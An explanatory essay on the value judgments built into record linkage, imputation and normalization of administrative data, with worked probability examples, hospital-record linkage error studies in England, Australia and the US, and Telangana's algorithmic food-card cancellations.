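# Value Judgments in the Cleaning of Administrative Records by Language Models

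## How records are matched, filled in and standardized

Administrative records, such as benefit claims, hospital admissions and tax returns, are records that an agency keeps to run a service. Different people fill them in at different times, sometimes for unrelated purposes, so the files contain duplicates, gaps and contradictions. Data cleaning means resolving these problems before anyone uses the files to count, pay or study people. Researchers have automated parts of it since about 1960 with written rules and statistical models. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to instructions, can now turn a messy table into a tidy one.

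Much of this work is uncontroversial, such as removing a stray space. But some of the choices are value judgments, because the data do not settle them and the answer depends on whose error one thinks worse or which category one thinks right. An invented example shows where these judgments arise. A benefits office holds one record and a tax office holds another.

| | Benefit claim | Tax record |
|---|---|---|
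| Surname | Jones | JONES |
| First name | Elizabeth | Betty |
| Date of birth | 3 April 1986 | 03/04/1986 |
| Postcode | LS6 3QT | M14 5RB |
| Job | dinner lady | school catering assistant |
| Earnings in May | £900 | £1,150 |
| Earnings in June | (blank) | (blank) |

Whoever cleans administrative records has to decide whether two records, such as one for Elizabeth and one for Betty, describe the same person. Statisticians call this task record linkage, and computer scientists often call it entity resolution. Deduplication is the same task within one file, followed by merging or deleting the duplicates. The possible errors are a false match, which joins records of different people, and a missed match, which leaves one person's records separate.

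Neither office has recorded a figure for June, so the cleaner can leave it blank or fill it in. Filling it in is called imputation, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as entering a value where the response is missing or unusable. The simplest method in that entry is to enter the variable's average. The cleaner could also repeat May's figure. Leaving June blank is not neutral either if the payment software treats blanks as zero.

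There are two figures for May, so the cleaner needs a rule for which source to believe when two differ (source precedence). The job titles need normalization, which means rewriting values into a standard form, such as one spelling of a name or a code from a fixed list of occupations.

These choices depend on one another. The two May figures contradict each other only if the records belong to one woman, since both may be right if the records belong to two. The birth dates agree only if the tax office writes the day before the month.

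### Scoring a pair of records

The standard method for linking records comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) by Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics. It treats each field of a record as a separate piece of evidence. The British government still uses their model daily to link people's records across courts, prisons and probation, through Splink, a free program described in the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*.

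Each field has two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and use nicknames, and clerks mistype. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. If the field agrees, the odds of a match are multiplied by m/u, and if it disagrees, they are multiplied by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

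If two files each hold the same 10,000 people, the odds that a randomly picked record from one file and a randomly picked record from the other belong to the same person are 1 to 9,999.

| Field | Result | m | u | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 / 0.01 | 90 |
| Birth date | agrees | 0.95 | 0.00005 | 0.95 / 0.00005 | 19,000 |
| First name | disagrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 / 0.99 | 0.101 |
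| Postcode | disagrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.2 / 0.999 | 0.200 |

The birth date provides most of the evidence for a match, since only one pair of strangers in 20,000 shares one. The four factors multiply to about 34,580. Dividing by 9,999 gives odds of about 3.46 to 1 in favour of a match, or a probability of about 78%.

Counting pairs gives the same answer and may be easier to picture. Of the 10,000 pairs that belong to the same person, about 171 would show this pattern of agreements and disagreements (10,000 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2). Of the 99,990,000 pairs that belong to different people, about 49 would show it by coincidence. So about 171 of the roughly 220 pairs that look like the Joneses belong to the same person.

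Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which is equivalent. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' formulas, a field that agrees has a weight of log2(m/u), and a field that is missing from a record has a separate weight. For the Joneses, the surname would add 6.5 and the birth date 14.2, while the first name would subtract 3.3 and the postcode 2.3.

The online guide *intro to probabilistic linkage* presents the model in Bayesian form, starting from prior odds. Fellegi and Sunter's theorem has no prior. They proved which rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided once the user has fixed the rates of false matches and missed matches. Undecided pairs go to clerical review, where a person inspects them, and Fellegi and Sunter wanted few of these because manual work was expensive.

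Koumarianos, Lefebvre and Malherbe (2024) point out in *Record Linkage*, an article for the French statistical office INSEE, that two files of 60,000 lines make 3.6 billion pairs. Rather than compare every pair, statisticians compare only records that agree on something reliable, such as year of birth. This is called blocking. Pairs outside the blocks count as non-matches without being scored. If the agency blocked on postcode area, the records for Elizabeth and Betty would be in different blocks and never be compared.

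The multiplication also assumes that a coincidence in one field doesn't make a coincidence in another more likely, which is not true of twins. Suppose the 10,000 people include 25 pairs of adult twins who share a surname and live apart. Each pair of twins adds two false pairs to the Jones pattern, because each twin's record in one file can be paired with the other twin's record in the second file. The 49 coincidences become about 99, and the probability drops from 78% to about 63%. Fellegi and Sunter believed the method "quite robust" to such departures if the files hold enough identifying information. That is fair, but four fields may not be enough. In the small example files that Koumarianos and colleagues print, the records of Maria Perez and Marina Perez, who were born on the same day and could be sisters, become a single record of a sales manager with a doctorate.

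The values of m are also averages, and the true value can differ between groups. If clerks often misspell one group's first names, m for that field might be 0.6 in that group instead of 0.9. A disagreement on first name should then count much less against a match, and the true probability for a pair like the Joneses would be about 93%. A program that applies one m to everybody will miss more of that group's matches. The Ministry of Justice lists this kind of unequal accuracy among Splink's risks, and researchers have measured it in English hospital records. *Causal Record Linkage* (2026) explains how linkage errors that depend on people's characteristics can bias later estimates of a treatment's effect.

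### What each mistake costs

A probability of 78% is not yet a decision. Write p for the probability of a match, cF for the cost of a false match and cM for the cost of a missed one. Linking the pair does harm only if the records belong to two people, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cF. Leaving them apart has an expected cost of p × cM. Linking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × cF < p × cM,

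which rearranges to

p > cF / (cF + cM).

The right-hand side is the match threshold, the probability above which an agency treats two records as belonging to the same person. If a false match and a missed match are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the two Jones records are linked. If a false match is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90% and the same records stay separate. Among the 220 lookalike pairs, linking all of them produces 49 false matches, and linking none produces 171 missed matches. Linking all of them does less harm if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a false match is nine times as bad, the 49 false matches do as much harm as 441 missed ones, so linking none is better. The better choice changes when a false match is about three and a half times as bad as a missed one.

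A false match might attach a stranger's wages to Elizabeth's claim and stop her payments, while a missed match might lead the office to overpay someone whose wages it failed to see. An official responsible for the budget and a claimant with rent due could both read the same 78% correctly and still want different thresholds.

Tepping, in *A Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968), based a linkage rule on the expected cost of such mistakes and tried it on the subscriber files of magazine publishers. Staff at one publisher put the cost of linking an order to the wrong subscriber at $6.01 and the cost of failing to link it to the right one at $2.59. If those were the only two options, the formula would give a threshold of 70%, and the Jones pair, at 78%, would pass. But Tepping also priced intermediate actions, such as treating a pair as a match for the time being while looking for more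 information. With these included, linking outright was the least expensive choice only above 92%, so the publisher would link the Jones pair provisionally and check. The threshold for linking outright therefore depends partly on whether anyone is willing to pay for further checking.

Tepping conceded that estimating the less tangible costs is largely a matter of judgment, but thought even rough guesses were extremely useful. That seems right for magazine publishers, who can find much of the cost of their errors in their own accounts. But a benefits office's accounts will show its overpayments, not the rent a claimant missed because of an error.

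Fixing error rates, as Fellegi and Sunter do, still requires a value judgment, and they suggest choosing the rates with the losses from errors in mind. More than fifty years later, Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, still describe the choice of thresholds as subjective.

Most of a file will be matched the same way under any sensible threshold. *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (Real World Data Science, 2023) uses a pair with a 94% match probability as its ambiguous case, and reports that most pairs have probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The Jones pattern would cover 171 people in 10,000, or under 2%. But the Ministry of Justice holds 19.6 million records from one magistrates' court system alone, and 2% of that is nearly 400,000.

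### Reporting the probability instead

Philosophers debated the same problem in science in the 1950s. Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. One would want far more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The cost formula expresses this argument in numbers. Philosophers now call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel.

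Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), started from the same observation and drew the opposite conclusion. A batch of polio vaccine might be given to children or to pet monkeys. The probability that it contains no active virus could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which use is intended. A single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis will therefore be wrong for either the physician or the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. So the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

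This advice is attractive to a linkage team. If the team publishes a figure of 78% for the Jones pair, a benefits office can apply its 90% threshold and a statistician can apply a 50% one.

Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that stating a probability of 78% already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 78%. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his position. The objection has a practical counterpart in record linkage, where a probability of 78% depends on estimates of m and u, on the assumption about coincidences, and on someone's decision that "Betty" and "Elizabeth" disagree, none of which is visible to a person who receives only the number.

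Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), bases the case against Jeffrey mainly on the earlier choices. The main example is a set of rat liver slides from a 1978 dioxin study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists classified the slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and arrived at different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists could not readily agree and decided by majority vote. A pathologist will tend to understate the danger of dioxin by calling every borderline growth harmless, or overstate it by calling every one malignant. Regulators then work from the counts, so before anyone computes a probability, the pathologists have already taken risks on the public's behalf that the public's decision-makers never get to weigh.

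The Ministry of Justice checks Splink's results through clerical review, in which people label pairs of records by hand. It does not treat these labels as the truth, because a reviewer cannot be sure whether two records match and different reviewers give different answers.

Philosophers still disagree about the argument. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's version and rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright grant that the objections work against some formulations, but defend the argument against Brian MacGillivray, who rejects it for risk assessment. Jeffrey's position is probably still the better one for a physicist who reports a measurement to other physicists, but record cleaning is a harder case for it because of what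 cleaners produce.

A cleaner can't follow Jeffrey's advice in a file of the usual form, which has either one row or two for Elizabeth Jones and a single number in the cell for May. The caseworker who opens the file doesn't see the 78%. Storing a single value amounts to accepting a hypothesis on behalf of every later user, including users for whom the cleaner never considered the consequences of an error.

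Statisticians can account for this uncertainty in their analyses. Kamat and Gutman treat the links themselves as missing data, which an analyst can impute several times. The Joneses would then be one person in about 78% of the linked files and two people in the rest. The analyst runs the same calculation on each file, and the spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty matters. This works for an average or a regression, but not for a payment, which must be either sent or withheld.

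Jeffrey's other option, a separate decision for each use, suits payments better. Splink usually links records automatically once the score passes a set threshold, but in some uses it lists possible matches and a member of staff makes the final decision. Staff can also record manual overrides, so that an error they have corrected does not come back. The Ministry of Justice (2026) keeps the intermediate files and charts from its linkage runs so that people can audit the process or challenge a link. By contrast, a cleaner who overwrites £900 with £1,150 and keeps neither the old figure nor the reason has made a silent edit. Nobody working from the file can then apply a different order of precedence, or even tell that there was a choice.

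### What a standard form leaves out

Statisticians normalize before they link, so as to compare like with like. Koumarianos and colleagues give the harmless case of "Bd", "boul" and "Boulevard". They also warn that zeal in removing errors can delete information: algorithms that code names by their sound may treat Lefebvre and Lefèvre as identical. (One of the authors is a Lefebvre.)

For the Joneses, a table of nicknames that turns Betty into Elizabeth would convert a disagreement into an agreement and raise the probability of a match from 78% to above 99.9%. Removing a postcode could also change the result. The Ministry of Justice removes invalid postcodes before linking. If one of the two Jones postcodes were invalid and removed, the field would drop out of the comparison, since Fellegi and Sunter give a missing value no weight in either direction. The probability would rise to about 94.5%,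 above even the stricter threshold. A cleaning step could therefore decide the case even after an agency had carefully debated whether a false match is nine times as bad as a missed one.

Cleaning job titles also requires deciding which distinctions to keep. Jeffrey's advice does not help with this, because "dinner lady" and "school catering assistant" may both be true, so there is no probability to report. In *Against Cleaning* (2019), Rawson and Muñoz describe the same problem with the New York Public Library's collection of historical menus, which volunteers had transcribed line by line. To count dishes, Rawson and Muñoz used scripts that grouped similar entries, including fifteen for potatoes au gratin that differed in capitals, punctuation and word order. They planned to replace each such group with one normalized value.

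When Rawson and Muñoz cleaned a set of transcribed menus, the software grouped an orange juice and an orange sherbet under "orange". To choose the right spelling for an oyster, they had to look up where it came from. Some variants were typing errors and others contained information about the food, and which was which depended on what a historian wanted to know. Rawson and Muñoz came to think that "cleaning" was the wrong word, because it assumes that messy data has a correct underlying order. They stopped overwriting the variants and instead built an index, a separate list of labels that each point to all the original transcriptions they cover. Somebody interested in nutrition or fish species could index the same menus differently without undoing any earlier work.

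An agency could do the same by storing an occupation code beside the claimant's own words instead of replacing them. This would take labour. Rawson and Muñoz had to handle every value themselves, and doubted that they could do so for the whole collection. The agency would also still have to choose how to classify each occupation, since any benefit rule that depends on occupation will use the code. But keeping the original words lets a claimant dispute the code, and lets the agency recode everyone if it changes its list.

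### Where a language model differs

Splink matches records without a language model. Its designers write down the fields, weights and threshold, so a person who disagrees with the threshold can find it and argue about it. The program can also display how much each field contributed to a score.

A language model can work from an instruction as loose as "remove the duplicates and standardize the job titles". In writing a new table, it may link records, fill gaps, choose between sources and recode occupations in one pass. It applies no stated threshold. Its training and the wording of the instruction produce some balance between false and missed matches, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. Rudner complained that scientists who make value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of their method out of control, and an agency that accepts such a table unexamined is in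 much the same position. The agency can add to the instruction that a false match is nine times as bad as a missed one, but it would have to test whether the links change accordingly.

The agency can also ask the model for a reason, but the answer is more text from the same model and may not match what it did. For example, the explanation might be that the Joneses share a birth date, when the model would have merged them even if their birth dates differed. The agency can check this by changing one of the dates and running the model again.

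## English hospital records and the people that matching misses

When a patient goes into an NHS hospital in England, the hospital sends a record to a national dataset called Hospital Episode Statistics. Officials use the dataset to allocate more than £100 billion a year, and researchers use it to ask, for example, how many children return to hospital within a year. To answer that, researchers need each patient to have the same identifier at every admission. Until 2021 the agency holding the records created one, the HESID, with fixed rules instead of the weights and probabilities that Splink uses. Neither the HESID nor any of the systems that researchers have compared with it used a language model.

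Two records received the same HESID if they agreed on sex and date of birth and also had one of the following in common:

1. the NHS number, which the health service gives to each registered patient;
2. the hospital, the hospital's own patient number and the postcode;
3. the postcode alone, unless the NHS numbers conflicted or the postcode was a communal one.

Hospitals do not submit names to the dataset, so a pair that failed these tests could not be matched by name instead. The designers wanted to keep false matches to a minimum, which means they had already judged them worse than missed matches, though nobody measured either error until 2015.

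### One patient counted as two

Suppose a girl is admitted to hospital in March and again in June. She is one patient with one readmission, but if her June record has a new postcode and no NHS number, the matching rules count her as two patients with no readmissions. The invented figures below show what happens when such missed matches are more common in one group than another.

| | Group A | Group B |
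|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who return once within a year | 20 | 20 |
| True readmission rate | 20% | 20% |
| Returning patients whose records fail to match | 1 | 5 |
| Patients in the linked file | 101 | 105 |
| Returning patients in the linked file | 19 | 15 |
| Readmission rate in the linked file | 18.8% | 14.3% |

Each missed match lowers the rate by removing a returning patient from the count and adding an extra patient to the total. The two groups are equally likely to return, but an analyst would see a gap of 4.5 percentage points. Missed matches can also make the sicker group appear healthier. If 24 people in group B really returned and the matching missed six of them, the file would show 18 returning patients out of 106, or 17.0%, which is lower than group A's rate.

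### The test on intensive care records

*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) measured the errors using data from the Paediatric Intensive Care Audit Network, where records had already been grouped by child. The network covers 33 children's intensive care units in England, Scotland and Wales, and its own staff enter and check the data. It gives each child an identifier by scoring seven fields, including names, with clerical review of doubtful pairs. The researchers applied the published HESID rules to 166,406 admissions from 2004 to 2014 and compared the results with the network's identifiers.

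By the network's count, 88,596 of the admissions (53.2%) were readmissions that should have matched. The rules missed 3,609 of them (4.1%) and produced 176 false matches among the other 77,810 admissions (0.2%). The apparent readmission rate was therefore 51.2%, which is two percentage points too low, or 3.8% of the true rate.

Some of the missed matches look avoidable. In 840 of them, the sex, birth date, hospital and local patient number agreed but the NHS number and postcode did not, and the second rule requires the postcode to match. Most of the false matches (131 of 176) involved a missing NHS number. For instance, the third rule would join the records of same-sex twins who live together and have no NHS numbers on file.

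The errors were more common in some ethnic groups than in others. The table shows the odds that a child had at least one error of each kind, relative to white children, adjusted for age, sex, deprivation, type of admission and hospital.

| Ethnic group | Odds of a missed match | Odds of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.35 | 3.16 |
| Black | 3.59 | 4.12 |
| Other | 2.38 | 3.23 |

The false-match column is based on only 82 children, so its exact values are uncertain. But if both columns are roughly right, making the rules stricter or looser can't solve the problem, because that only trades one error for the other, and Black children had more of both.

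Younger children also had more missed matches, and a missing postcode roughly tripled the odds. But children from the most deprived areas had somewhat lower odds of a missed match than those from the least deprived (odds ratio 0.79). The researchers suggest that staff may be unfamiliar with some naming conventions. Because the HESID rules ignore names, this could only cause missed matches indirectly, perhaps when a clerk searches for a child's NHS number by name and fails to find it.

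Hagger-Johnson and colleagues also varied the rule for what counts as a valid postcode. The strictest version raised missed matches to 7.3% without reducing false matches, which stayed at 0.2%. A relaxed version, which only removed the spaces, lowered missed matches from 4.1% to 3.8% but raised false matches from 0.2% to 3.4%. In this file that means about 270 fewer missed matches and 2,500 more false ones. An agency should prefer the relaxed version only if it thinks a missed match is more than about nine times as bad as a false one.

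The network's identifiers themselves come from matching and review, so they may contain mistakes. Children in intensive care are also an unusual group, and their records are more complete than most hospital records, so the researchers expected higher error rates in the national file.

### The same rules in the national file

Two years later, the expectation proved right for old records and wrong for recent ones. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017) examined 417,259 inpatient records from 1998 to 2015 in *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*. They chose patients born on the 13th or 28th of a month because clerks often enter the 1st or 15th when they don't know a birthday, and nobody can mistake 13 or 28 for a month. No outside source showed which records belonged to the same patient, so they built their own reference set by scoring extra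 fields, such as the patient's family doctor and diagnoses, and reviewing the results by hand.

The HESID rules missed 8.6% of matches in 1998–2003, 1.3% in 2004–2009 and 0.4% in 2010–2015. Better recording probably explains much of the improvement. Among children under four, the share of records without an NHS number fell from 61.2% in the first period to 0.7% in the last.

The ethnic gaps were also smaller than in intensive care. In the first period the rules missed 6.8% of matches for white patients, 7.0% for Black and Asian patients, and 11.7% for Chinese and other patients. By the last period the figures ranged from 0.3% for white patients to 0.9% for Chinese and other patients. These rates are a reason not to apply the odds of 3.59 for Black children to every hospital patient, but they do not refute that figure, because they are raw rates for a different population. Patients with an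 address outside England gained much less from the improvement, and the rules still missed 31.6% of their matches in 2010–2015.

The invented table has a close counterpart in the records of patients of "no fixed abode", many of them homeless. The answer key contained 782 such patients, but the HESID counted them as 1,031. As a result, their odds of readmission within a year appeared to be 0.40 times those of patients from less deprived areas, instead of 0.58 times. A health service using these figures to plan care for homeless people would have underestimated how often they return to hospital.

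The HESID also exaggerated the rise in readmission between the first period and the last (an odds ratio of 2.20, against 2.08 in the answer key), because better matching found more of the readmissions in later years. Contrary to expectation, the errors slightly narrowed the difference between Black and white patients. The odds for Black patients relative to white patients were 0.81 under the HESID and 0.78 in the answer key.

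Hagger-Johnson and colleagues then added a Fellegi-Sunter-style scoring step for records the rules had left unlinked. Missed matches fell from 2.3% to 0.7% over the whole period. The largest group of recovered links (3,642) joined records with the same sex, birth date and postcode, no NHS number to compare, and different local patient numbers. Such pairs would already have matched under the 2015 reading of the third rule, but the 2017 reading allowed a match only if the local number or hospital code was blank. The agency treated its code as proprietary, so both teams reconstructed the rules from published descriptions, and part of the measured error depends on which description was right.

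### What replaced the HESID

NHS Digital, the agency then in charge, retired the HESID in September 2021. Its replacement, Person_ID, also applies to earlier years, according to NHS Digital's *Hospital Episode Statistics data changes from 2021*. The new method looks up each hospital record in the Personal Demographics Service, a national register of NHS patients, instead of comparing hospital records with one another.

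According to NHS Digital's *Technical details of the data linkage algorithm*, more than 99% of hospital records match on NHS number and date of birth. For the rest, the software searches the register by birth date, gender and postcode, and accepts a result only if exactly one person fits. The old third rule could merge the records of same-sex twins at one address, but the new search finds two candidates and rejects both, so the likely error is now a missed match.

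If a record matches nobody in the register, the system checks it against a separate store of earlier unmatched records. If it matches several entries there, the hospital data keep the first match, which is not always the same one. A record with too little information even for this store gets a one-time identifier, so a patient with several such records looks like several people. According to NHS Digital, people who may have no NHS number include overseas visitors, long-term mental health patients and private patients. In June 2024 the agency found the opposite fault in some outpatient data, where records that should have had unique one-time identifiers were sharing them. NHS Digital's *Person_ID and Token_Person_ID in HES outpatients 2022/23* reports that the agency has since fixed this.

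Stone (2023), in *Which people are most affected by changes to data linkage methodology*, compared the identifiers used before and after the switch on 979 million records of people aged 55 or under. The old method found 59 million people and the new one found 55 million. The new method merged about 6.5 million old identities into 2.5 million and split another 0.4 million into 1.1 million. Roughly 91% of records kept the same grouping. The lower count does not prove that the new method is more accurate, because false matches also reduce the count.

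It remains unclear who gains and who loses from the new method of linking family doctors' records to hospital data. Chan, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Linking primary care data from Clinical Practice Research Datalink to secondary care*, describe it as an improvement but warn that it depends heavily on the date of birth, and that a record without one automatically fails to match. They do not know whether it excludes people with varying names or patchy records more often than the method it replaced. NHS England is already using Splink to build a possible successor. Laidler, Imaz Blanco and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Probabilistic Linkage Pipeline Improving Linkage Quality and Explainability in Healthcare*, report preliminary gains in linkage quality of up to 19% over the existing method, and plan to give users the match probability with each link.

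### Which groups do worst

Many studies of unequal linkage error link one file to another and look at who fails to match. This mixes up people the software missed with people who were never in the second file. In one American case, patients in a surgical register failed to match Medicare claims largely because they did not have Medicare.

Australian researchers avoided the problem by deduplicating four health datasets one at a time and checking the results against links that specialist units had already established. The datasets ranged from 0.8 million emergency visits in South Australia to 19.9 million hospital admissions in New South Wales. Younger people had worse matches in all four, and people in remote areas had more missed matches in three. In Western Australia's hospital data, the software missed 10.4% of matches for remote patients and 3.7% for patients in major cities.

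Deprivation had no consistent effect. Matching errors affected poorer patients more in Western Australia's hospital data, but richer patients more in New South Wales, where private hospitals had not supplied names. This makes the English result on deprivation less surprising. A group's risk depends on which fields a system uses and whose records lack them, so a finding from one dataset is a poor guide to another. The researchers also tried a separate match threshold for each group, which made almost no difference. The errors had little effect on admission rates, but that result covers only one statistic.

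The findings on sex also differ. In the English intensive care records, boys and girls had about the same odds of a missed match. In South Australia's emergency data, the software missed 3.8% of matches for women and 1.9% for men. Surnames may partly explain this, since women change theirs more often and the English rules did not use names.

*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the Fellegi-Sunter model on four pairings of health and death records in Indiana. Two reviewers judged each of 62,000 record pairs, and a third settled disagreements. Asian, Black and white patients all had worse matches in the newborn screening data than in the state's health information exchange, so the choice of file mattered a great deal here too. But the comparison by race included a pair only if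 both records gave the same race, so it left out patients with a blank or contradictory entry, who may well be the hardest to match.

### Fingerprints and better training data

*Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records* (Gross and Mueller-Smith, 2021) exposes a further weakness in using human reviewers as the answer key. It uses court records from Harris County, Texas, and records from the Texas state prisons. Both systems identify people by fingerprint but keep the names and birth dates as clerks typed them. The court file holds 1.3 million people under 1.7 million combinations of name and birth date. The fingerprints show which combinations belong to the same person, so no one has to judge by eye.

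Comparison with fingerprints showed that human reviewers were too reluctant to declare a match, especially for Hispanic people and women. They gave too much weight to differences in names and too little to agreement on dates of birth. A program trained on such reviewers' decisions can make the same errors, and a test that treats those decisions as the truth will not detect them. This problem may affect the Indiana results and, to some extent, the English ones.

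Gross and Mueller-Smith trained their own matcher on a million pairs labelled using fingerprints and tested it on 16.6 million others. The matcher is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Their preferred version also considers whether two records agree on sex and ethnicity, so it can learn, for instance, to rely less on surnames when comparing women. The ten methods they compared missed between 12% and 28% of true matches, with the random forests and neural networks missing the fewest. For most methods, 6% to 8% of the links were false. They report that their approach improves on earlier work particularly for women and minorities.

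This is good evidence that some of the inequality comes from the training data rather than from the names themselves. The matcher also performed well on Washington State voters and on artificially corrupted death records, which partly answers the worry that people charged with crimes in Texas are unrepresentative. But few agencies hold fingerprints, and a matcher built around names can't be used on a dataset without them, like England's. Blocking also excluded 4.8% of the true matches before they reached the model.

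A recent simulation suggests that better matching cannot fully make up for worse recording. In *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) added realistic errors to the names in 848,566 entries from North Carolina's voter register and tried to link the damaged records to the originals. When every ethnic group had the same number of errors, the gaps in missed matches were modest, even though the kinds of error differed between groups. The gaps became much larger when minority voters had far more errors than white voters. In that case, a standard method that compares spellings and gives rare names more weight missed 15.3% of matches for white voters and 51.5% for Hispanic voters.

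Lam and colleagues also tried a new method that compares first names by features such as length and the ratio of vowels to consonants. It cut the Hispanic figure to 28.3% but raised the white figure to 18.1%. Overall, false matches rose from 0.55% to 4.28%, because different people's names can have similar features. The researchers chose the unequal error rates as a stress test, so the percentages are not estimates for real voters. They do illustrate an agency's choice between accepting nearly eight times as many false matches to narrow the gap and paying staff to record minority patients' and claimants' details as accurately as everyone else's.

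## Telangana's welfare database and the wrong car owner

The Indian state of Telangana links records to decide which families may buy subsidized food, so a false match can make a household lose its subsidized rice, whereas errors in linking hospital records mostly distort statistics. The state's system, Samagra Vedika, builds a profile of each resident from up to 30 government databases, including those on vehicles, houses, land, electricity, water connections and pensions. It matches records using an older kind of machine learning, not a language model.

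Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed Samagra Vedika in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state began trying it on food cards that year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a Pulitzer Center investigation with Al Jazeera. The system was meant to check whether claimants, whom India could already identify by a biometric number called Aadhaar, were poor enough to qualify.

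Telangana issues a food card to the oldest woman in a family. The family's annual income must be below 150,000 rupees in the countryside or 200,000 in a city (about $1,800 and $2,400). Nobody in the family may have a regular job, own a business such as a shop, or own a four-wheeled vehicle. If the software finds a close enough match to a record that indicates the family breaks any of these rules, it marks the claimant as ineligible.

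The databases have no common identifier for matching records. Amnesty International, which studied the system in 2023, found that names and addresses appear in all of them, but dates of birth and fathers' names only in some. Spellings also vary between files. The same person may be "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another, so a rule requiring identical names would miss many true matches. The software instead scores pairs of records, as Splink does.

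### From Syed Ali to Syed Hyder Ali

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. The family's old card entitled her and her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. The state cancelled the card in 2016. She applied for a new one and waited four years. In 2021, the year Syed Ali died of mouth cancer, officials turned her down on the grounds that the household had a car, but the car belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali.

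Neither the state nor Posidex has published how the two men's records scored, but the similarity of their names probably caused the error. Software that allows for a dropped middle name will tend to allow for a missing "Hyder". Syed and Ali are also common names in Hyderabad, so sharing them is weak evidence that two records describe one man. A birth date or a father's name would probably have distinguished the two, if both records contained one. S Q Masood, an activist who took the cancellations to court, gave a similar explanation in *Hyderabad cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified*, saying that the software treats two people with the same name in the same locality as one.

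The false match listed Syed Ali as a car owner. The rules apply to families, so the car also counted against his wife. One forbidden asset is enough to disqualify a family, so it didn't matter that census records listed theirs as below the poverty line. It is unclear whether the car also explains the cancellation in 2016, when the state was still only testing the system on food cards.

Checking whole families against several asset registers makes such an error more likely. Suppose each adult has a hypothetical 1% chance of a false match in each of four registers. If the errors are independent, an adult living alone has a 3.9% chance of at least one false match, and a household of five adults has an 18.2% chance. Missed matches don't offset these errors for the families concerned, because a missed match can only hide an asset from the state.

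### Overruling the system

Before 2016, officials decided on applications after visiting homes and inspecting documents. The state still required the visits after that, but told officials to check Samagra Vedika's result before making a decision. They could either accept the result or give reasons and evidence for rejecting it, so disagreeing with the software took more work than agreeing with it. Bee says nobody came to her home.

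Many officials also believed the software. In The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich a living man dead*, a reporter who visited three Indian states with such systems writes that officials said they followed the algorithm because "people lie and hide their wealth". To anyone who thinks this way, a poor woman wrongly matched to a car looks exactly like a rich woman who is lying, so false matches are hard to recognize.

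Bee had to prove that her husband did not own a car. With help from Masood's non-profit, ASEEM, she found the vehicle's registration number and traced the real owner. The officials accepted that the algorithm had made an error but still refused her, saying the family's income was too high. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, this was untrue. She also qualified under separate criteria for widows and people over 60. The second refusal was the officials' decision and did not result from the match between the two men. However, a different false match might have produced the income figure.

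### How many families

From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot be responsible for all of this, because the state did not use it for food cards in 2014 or 2015 and some of the families were ineligible. The News Minute reports that officials considered 17 parameters before cancelling a card, and that the families' lawyer also complained of wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers. A clerk's typing error can make a family lose its card even if the matching software works perfectly.

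The best evidence comes from a recheck that the Supreme Court ordered in 2022. By July of that year, the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. At about 3.2 people per card, the average in the state's 2025 figures, those cards would provide food for about 50,000 people.

The Pulitzer Center investigation concludes that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. "At least" is too strong, because the families who applied were not a random sample of those who had lost cards, and some may have become poor enough to qualify only after the cancellation. But many wrongly excluded families may never have heard about the recheck. The approvals also don't show whether a card was cancelled because of a false match, an outdated income figure or a mistyped number.

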